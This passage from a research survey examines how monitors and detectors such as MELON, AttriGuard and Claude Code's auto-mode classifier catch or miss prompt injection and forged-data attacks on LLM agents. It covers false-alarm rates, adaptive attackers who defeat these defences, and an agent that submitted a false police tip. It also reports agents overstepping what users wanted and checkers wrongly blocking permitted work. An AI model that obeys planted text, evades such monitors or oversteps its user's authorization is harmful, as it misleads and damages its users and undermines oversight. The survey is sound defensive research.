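The attack's inventors wrote all 108 test cases, only nine of them for banking, and tested one model from December 2025. Different attacks or a newer model could change the percentages. The contrast between the two kinds of attack is more reliable, because the same agent resisted nearly every planted order but accepted about half the forged records.

Some data attacks produce no harmful action for a monitor to detect. In a separate demonstration on ChatGPT and Claude, an attacker sent an email containing a forged second email that appeared to come from someone else. When the user asked who had sent the message, the assistant named the wrong person. The attack requires only one tool call, which is to read the email as the user asked.

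### MELON

Unlike these defences, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent again with different input to look for planted instructions. The reasoning is that an agent carrying out an attacker's task no longer depends much on what its user requested. If the agent makes the same tool call without the user's request, something in the outside text probably caused it.

At each step, MELON works as follows:

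1. The agent proposes its next tool call.
2. MELON gives the same model the tool results so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. MELON compares the agent's proposed call with the calls from this masked run and earlier ones. If it finds a close match, it stops the agent.

MELON keeps the masked run's earlier calls because that run has no other work to do and may start on the attacker's task sooner than the real agent. It compares the meaning of calls instead of their exact wording. For emails, it compares only the recipients.

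On an agent using GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of instruction attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. Task completion without an attack fell from 80.4% to 68.0%, and the number of model calls doubled.

MELON raised false alarms on nine ordinary tasks, or 9.28%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to do whatever an outside source said, such as completing the to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to a real danger, and they may be right, but the alarms also show that MELON cannot distinguish an honest list from a malicious one when the user has told the agent to follow it.

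Of 66 attacks that MELON missed on three models, 72.7% worked through the agent's written reply, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no harmful tool call to compare.

### AttriGuard

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and rewrites the outside text so that it still supplies facts but has less power to direct the agent. If the agent then makes the same tool call, AttriGuard treats the call as supported by the user's request.

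He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the outside text on a tool call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the call with the original text, and p₀(c) is its probability when the text can only inform the agent. A large difference means the text is steering the agent. Commercial models generally don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard instead checks whether the call reappears in one replay.

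A language model rewrites each tool result for the replay. It turns data structures into sentences, so a record with an amount of 100 and a recipient X becomes "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X." It also turns commands into descriptions, so an order to send a file becomes a statement that the text calls for sending one. An optional third change weakens justifications, so a payment described as necessary becomes one that is relevant according to the text.

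The replay keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed, so that small differences in planning don't add up over a long task. AttriGuard then applies these checks:

- If the replay doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.
- If the replay uses the same tool with the same inputs, the call goes ahead.
- If only the inputs differ, a model judge decides whether the original call fits the user's task.

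The agent itself continues to work from the original text, because the rewriting can lose details that it needs.

In tests on AgentDojo with four models, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four standard instruction attacks to zero or nearly zero. He and colleagues report that ordinary task completion fell by about 3%, although one Llama model lost roughly 20% on travel tasks, some of which need up to 18 tool calls. Each task took about three times as long. The rewriting matters a great deal, since 12.2% of one set of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard only turned data structures into sentences.

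He and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence and could try 200 times on each of 61 cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this attacker defeated AttriGuard in 6.6% of cases and MELON in 82.0%. MELON's low error rate on standard attacks therefore did not predict how well it would resist an attacker who knew how it worked.

AttriGuard's tests excluded two kinds of attack: those that change only the agent's written output, and those on tasks where the user lets outside content fully determine an action or a critical input. These exclusions removed four user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases. The paper's example is a user who asks an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. If an attacker uses the page to make the agent email Carol, AttriGuard should block it. But if the attacker only wants the email to go to the wrong one of the two, changing the page's language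 is enough, and the user has allowed the language to determine the recipient.

### Influence without wrongdoing

A legitimate action can depend heavily on outside data. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. In one version, the user types Alice's account number. In another, a banking tool supplies it. The user has authorized the same payment to the same account both times, but only the second depends on outside data.

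They built 24 pairs of cases that differed only in where such a value came from. They calculated a score based on CausalArmor, a defence that removes parts of the context one at a time to estimate how much each part supports an action. A lower score means the outside text contributed more, which CausalArmor treats as a sign of attack.

Moving the value from the request to the tool lowered the score in all 24 pairs with both scoring models. The average drop was 1.18 with a Llama model and 1.01 with Google's Gemma. Replacing the authorized action with an unauthorized one, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice, lowered the score by a further 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma.

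The score responds to attacks, but it responds more strongly to a harmless change in where a value came from. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged no authorized action, the score caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

AgentWatcher, which asks a language model to reason about the most influential text, did better only when the outside text agreed with the user. In that case, it flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and only four of 24 authorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions, authorized or not. An attacker could therefore make legitimate actions look suspicious by adding a conflicting instruction, although Ahad and colleagues did not test whether this would stop an agent from finishing its work.

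When tested independently, AttriGuard blocked 113 of 240 authorized actions (47.1%) and 87 of 240 unauthorized ones (36.3%). The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed no sign that AttriGuard blocked unauthorized actions more often.

The order of AttriGuard's checks explains much of this. In 138 of the unauthorized trials but only 70 of the authorized ones, the replay produced exactly the same call, so AttriGuard allowed it without sending it to the judge. The judge blocked 85.1% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed, compared with 66.3% of the authorized ones.

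These results look far worse than those of He and colleagues, partly because the tests measured different things. Ahad and colleagues supplied the unauthorized actions themselves instead of waiting for an attack to make an agent choose them. They also ran complete agents on 14 ordinary tasks with conflicting outside text. In those runs, AttriGuard reduced the rate of unauthorized outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. AttriGuard can evidently stop many planted instructions, but whether a call survives the replay is weak evidence of whether the user authorized it.

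In those complete runs, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of those cases. AttriGuard also wrongly blocked nine legitimate proposals, and the agent never completed the authorized action in any of them. The tested version had a flaw that let 18 of 168 sensitive calls run without the usual check after AttriGuard had intervened.

### Would a second run catch forged data?

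There appears to be no published test of MELON or AttriGuard against agent data injection. What follows is inference from how they work.

One example is the product review that imitates a "Read More" button but carries the number of the real "Buy Now" button. In the masked run, MELON would prompt the agent to summarize the page and follow any instructions. The fake button describes a page element rather than giving an instruction, so the agent would probably not click it in that run. MELON would then find no matching call and let the real agent buy the product.

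AttriGuard would probably miss this attack too. Its rewritten page would still describe a "Read More" button with the attacker's number, and the user would still want a summary of the reviews. The agent would have the same reason to click in the replay as in the original run.

It is less certain whether MELON would catch the forged maintainer comment. The comment recommends a command, and MELON's neutral prompt tells the model to carry out instructions, so the masked run might produce the same command, in which case MELON would stop the attack. However, a genuine recommendation from a maintainer could set off the same alarm, for the same reason the to-do lists did.

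AttriGuard might catch some forged comments by accident. When its rewriting model turns the comments into sentences, it may correctly treat the whole forgery as part of the stranger's comment. The replay would then contain no recommendation from a maintainer, and AttriGuard would block the command. But the rewriting model could also make the same mistake as the agent. CaMeL's quarantined model does a similar job, and it was fooled often enough that a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

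Running more masked copies would not necessarily help. Zhu and colleagues prove that if MELON averages the results of n different neutral prompts, its chance of missing an attack is at most:

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

Here μ is the expected similarity between the original and masked calls during an attack, and θ is the threshold for an alarm. The bound shrinks quickly as n grows, but it holds only if μ is greater than θ. Forged data that produces no matching call would put μ below θ, and then averaging over more prompts would make a miss more likely.

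A test for forged data would have to change only what strangers wrote. For the GitHub task, conventional software could use the real author field to remove every comment not written by a maintainer, then run the agent again. A genuine recommendation would remain, but a forged one would be removed with the comment that contained it. This would test the adapted rule from Clarkson and Schneider quite directly. But software that can sort comments this reliably could remove the strangers' comments before the agent's first run, making the second unnecessary.

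Even this test fails for the caterer's payment. The account number belongs in the body of the email, so removing untrusted text would remove a genuine number as well as a false one. Recording the source of every value, as Agent-Sentry does, would not distinguish the two either, because both would come from an email in the caterer's name. To find out whose account it is, the user or the software needs a source the attacker does not control, such as the signed contract or a phone call to the caterer.

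## False alarms, missed attacks and attackers who adapt

Even a monitor that receives the right evidence makes mistakes, and false alarms become a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and 10 of those runs involve an attack. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it also flags 1% of the harmless runs. On an average day it raises:

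- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms
- 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, the company needs about 21 full-time analysts just to check alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, false alarms fall to about 10 a day and roughly half of all alarms are real. Catching more attacks would help far less, since catching all ten would add only half a true alarm a day.

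Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If π is the share of runs that attackers target, d the share of attacks the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half the alarms to be real, f has to be about as small as π.

This problem doesn't show up in most published tests because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the eleven varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2%, which is 200 times the rate in the example above, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one.

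Classifiers that scan incoming text can also produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested one that ranked injections above harmless text almost perfectly. When harmless inputs outnumbered injections nine to one, 89.3% of the inputs it flagged were injections. At 999 to one, that share fell to 7.0%.

False alarms also add up when software checks one document or run many times. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that divides a document into N windows and flags the whole document if any window looks suspicious. If each window of a harmless document has an independent probability f of causing a false alarm, the chance of flagging the document is 1 − (1 − f)^N. When f is 1%, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows has a 98% chance of a false alarm. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a run, so a checker that reviews each call needs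 a much lower false-alarm rate per check than one that reviews the run once.

### False positive rates on harmless work

*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) reports an especially high false alarm rate. A language model trained to classify agent traces flagged 10 of 15 harmless ones (66.7%) as malicious. With so few traces, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to over 80%. The model labelled the other five "suspicious", so it cleared none of them. One harmless run queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and the model flagged it as data theft. Another tested software and deployed it to a staging server, and the model flagged it as an attempt to gain privileges. Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The model had apparently learned to treat any sequence of several steps as a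 threat.

Other trace detectors from the research literature do much better, but none comes close to 0.01%. The table applies their rates to the example of 100,000 runs a day with 10 attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 |
| Example with fewer false alarms | 95% | 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 |
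| Agent-Sentry | 96.8% | 3.6% | 3,600 | 9.7 |
| Zavrak's best detector | 92.7% | 7.1% | 7,100 | 9.3 |
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | 97.0% | about 7.7% | 7,700 | 9.7 |
| Del Rosario's classifier | 60% | 66.7% | 66,700 | 6.0 |

AgentSpy is not in the table because it was tested on only 32 harmless runs, too few to estimate its false alarm rate reliably. It raised no false alarms in those runs, but a detector that wrongly flags 9% of harmless runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of the same result.

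False alarm rates vary even more widely among classifiers for tool results. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls for the tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service work. The data contained no injections, so every flag was a false alarm. Across fifteen detectors, the share of harmless results flagged ranged from zero to 78.5% on AgentDojo and from zero to 93.1% on τ-bench. One detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible injection score. An agent that stopped whenever PIGuard flagged something would have failed 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present.

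PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, both at a 1% false positive rate. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The best detector on both agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on agent-style inputs and shared no data with any of the benchmarks. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, with false positive rates of 0.0% and 0.7% at its default setting. A detector can therefore raise few false alarms on harmless tool output, but 339 outputs from AgentDojo are too few to establish a false positive rate as low as 0.01%.

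### Why normal behaviour is hard to learn

General-purpose agents lack the clinic agent's fixed procedure, and their users keep giving them new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measured how new tools affect the detectors by varying "tool coverage", the share of tool calls in the test whose tool had also appeared in training. The ranking of the detectors changed as coverage fell and reversed below about 50%, so the winner of the original test would have been a poor choice for an agent with many new tools. A company whose staff connect agents to new MCP servers every week would face this problem constantly. Hiding some tool names during training largely removed the reversal.

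Performance fell further when detectors were tested on a different benchmark. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent runs, did no better than guessing on recorded runs from AgentDojo, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. One of them had reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, a model judge that needed no training on either set, reached 0.930. It would still raise about nine false alarms for every true one when run on an open model at an attack rate of 2%.

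The choice of harmless examples can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) revisits a detector for attacks that use an agent's stored memory to leak data. The detector's false positive rate was originally measured on sessions in which the memory was poisoned but the agent leaked nothing. The follow-up used 4,360 harmless sessions in which an agent recalled something from memory and then drafted or sent a status email to its team. The detector flagged any run in which the agent recalled something and then sent a message. Data theft through memory follows the same sequence and differs only in the recipient's address, which the detector's designers had chosen to leave out of its checks.

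### Figures from monitors in use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports test results for the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. None of the 52 came from an attacker, so the 17% is weak evidence of how often the classifier would miss an attack.

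The 0.4% applies to single actions, so if the errors were independent, a run with 100 checked actions would have a one in three chance of at least one wrong block. But a wrong block is much less disruptive here than in the opening example. The harness returns the refusal to the model, which usually finds another way to do the task, and a person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. The best answer to the base-rate argument is that a false positive rate that would overwhelm a team of analysts can be tolerable if software handles the false alarms by itself. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, include a block, but it does not report how many of those blocks were correct.

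An independent test produced far worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and compared each decision with a list of what the agent was allowed to change.

| Product | Permitted actions wrongly blocked | Forbidden actions wrongly approved |
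|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 37% (19 of 52) | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Codex | 10% (12 of 116) | 93% (78 of 84) |
| Qwen Code | 31% (15 of 49) | 80% (28 of 35) |

The difference from Anthropic's 0.4% probably comes mostly from the choice of actions. A cautious classifier is most likely to block deletions and restarts, whereas an engineer's ordinary work includes many safer commands. On AgentDojo tasks, where the researchers measured only wrong blocks, the rates were lower, at about 12%, 0.7% and 13%.

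Missing information, not just poor judgment, helps explain the high rate of wrong approvals. In 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. For example, a user asked for old files to be deleted without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. When Yang and colleagues added such rules to the requests, wrong approvals fell to between 8% and 26%, and wrong blocks to 2% or 3%. Switching to a stronger model did not help reliably. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to cut Claude Code's wrong approvals from 10 to 1, but it did so by refusing to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block. Wrong blocks on the AgentDojo tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

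The value of such a checker depends on how well people catch dangerous commands without it. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code and each met one clearly dangerous command among the approval prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of the time. The gap between the testers and the classifier is large, even considering that the testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects and that Anthropic sells the product.

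OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents comes closest to the 0.01% in the opening example. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest, an alert rate of at most 0.01%. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI's own staff testing the system on purpose. But the monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model, not for hijacking, and it reviews runs only after they finish. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but it covers only problems that somebody had already noticed, so the share of missed cases is still unknown.

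### How often attackers plant text

The figure of 10 attacks in the opening example is an assumption, because no company appears to have published the share of its agent runs that attackers target. Measurements of the public web give some idea of that share. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for phrases typical of planted instructions. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. More than half of the initial matches were false, often because a page was discussing prompt injection.

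Few of the injections were serious attacks. Across this search and two smaller ones, more than half tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense such as strings of random numbers. Many others came from website owners who wanted to protect their content or identify bots. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections tried to extract secrets. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests on 13 models, compliance with the injections peaked at 8%, for smaller models given the page as plain text, and dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved.

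Google searched monthly archives of the public web and reached a similar conclusion. Most of the initial matches were harmless text, and the attacks it found were mostly unsophisticated. But the number it classified as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Both searches matched known phrases, so they would miss planted text that gives no orders, such as the forged maintainer comment. They also could not reach private inboxes, support tickets or calendars, where an attacker can target a single company. Criminals are now preparing to attack through such private channels. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools for sale on closed forums that plant instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint calls these tools experimental and suspects that most criminals have not switched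 to them because deceiving people still works so well.

Malicious AI tools are already common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET found thousands of them, and tens of thousands more that were suspicious, in the first half of 2026. Installing a malicious tool gives the attacker access without any planted text.

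### How people discovered the known cases

Outside researchers found most of the publicly documented cases. They searched the web for planted text, watched criminal forums or, as with agentjacking, staged the attack themselves. Proofpoint writes that research and speculation have driven the vast majority of reporting so far. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found the one confirmed criminal case it describes, a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade an AI system that reviews ads to approve it.

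This record overrepresents attacks that are visible from outside, because researchers can find text on a public page but not an agent that quietly paid the wrong account inside a company. By contrast, in the survey that Zenity cites, existing security tools detected most of the respondents' incidents, but a survey also counts only the incidents that somebody noticed. There appears to be no public count of how many attacks monitoring caught and how many the victims discovered from the damage.

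Detection can be slow even when nobody is trying to hide anything. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, with no attacker involved. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that detecting and reporting this took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Detection alone may have been quicker, since the two months include the time taken to tell the police. A payment to a new supplier may be harder to detect because it is much less unusual for an agent than a false murder tip.

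### Attackers who adapt

All the detection rates so far come from attacks that stayed the same throughout the test. A real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, only one included attackers who adapt.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how much adapting helps attackers against agents that read web pages. It tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of them. When software could revise each attack, with up to 64 attempts in all, success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and 78.81% to 95.41% against the other five. Many of these attacks only changed the agent's answer. When an attack required the agent to change something in an application, the success rate was 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5.

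Dedicated defences have also performed badly against attackers who adapt. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarizes two earlier studies. In one, adaptive attackers beat each of eight published defences against indirect prompt injection more than half the time. In the other, which also covered jailbreaks, where users try to persuade a model to break its own rules, they succeeded over 90% of the time against twelve defences. The MELON defence also failed most of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

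Anthropic has published better results, but against a weaker attacker. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. The testers had tuned the attacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones. The same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time with auto mode switched off, so nearly all the resistance came from the models, and the test was a poor measure of what the classifier added. A separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, focused on the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it against the attacks that Apollo shared.

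Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But about 99 of those attempts would set off alarms, as the NCSC's David C points out in his case for monitoring. Whether this helps depends on the false positive rate, because an analyst who might notice a run of similar attempts among ten alarms a day would probably miss it among a thousand.

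### Whether several layers fail together

Defenders seldom claim that one detector is enough. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. Defenders usually propose combining several imperfect layers, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Anthropic's auto mode, for instance, uses two layers that the company says "compound". The first scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning for the model. The second reviews the agent's proposed actions without receiving the tool results, so text that fooled the agent cannot directly fool the reviewer.

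A second layer of monitoring helps less when it misses the same attacks as the first. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If they share a weakness, both can miss the same 10%, and the second layer adds nothing.

If either layer can block an action, their false positive rates roughly add up. Blocking only when both flag it reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The action reviewer in auto mode uses this second approach for its own two stages. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. This reduces the false positive rate to 0.4% but raises the share of overeager actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

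The evidence is fairly favorable to defenders for one pairing, a detector in front of a model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that attacks missed by two production detectors succeeded against small open models about as often as the attacks they caught (39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46%). This is close to what we would expect if the detectors' misses and the models' failures were independent. The detectors still missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked, so adding one would have reduced the overall success rate from a little over 40% to between 22% and 29%.

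Different language models, however, tend to fail together. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.73%). If the models had failed independently, that share would have been at most 13%. Sonnet 5 was the hardest to attack and failed on about 314 tasks, so around nine in ten of its failures were on tasks where every other model also failed. The software revised the attacks separately for each model, so these results do not show that a single text would beat them all. They do suggest that using a second model to judge the first gives less protection than multiplying their error rates would imply. Forged data is an even harder case. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, the input classifier caught none of it, so adding that classifier to the model judge would have stopped no more of these attacks.

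*Beyond Pattern Matching* therefore recommends combining signals that work by different mechanisms, such as a record of where data came from. A permission check is another such signal, since it applies written rules that an attacker's text cannot override. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one such check, Progent. Ordinary attacks succeeded against it 4.2% of the time and adapted attacks 2.6%, so adapting did not help the attacker. The test used only one hand-written method of adapting, and a more determined attacker might do better. Progent also missed some of Choi and colleagues' forged data.

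Gusto combines both kinds of layer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how Gusto sends its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy that inspects prompts and restricts tools, and gives the agents narrow permissions. These controls apply before the auto mode classifier reviews anything. One Gusto engineer still switches auto mode off for work on production infrastructure and checks every tool call by hand.
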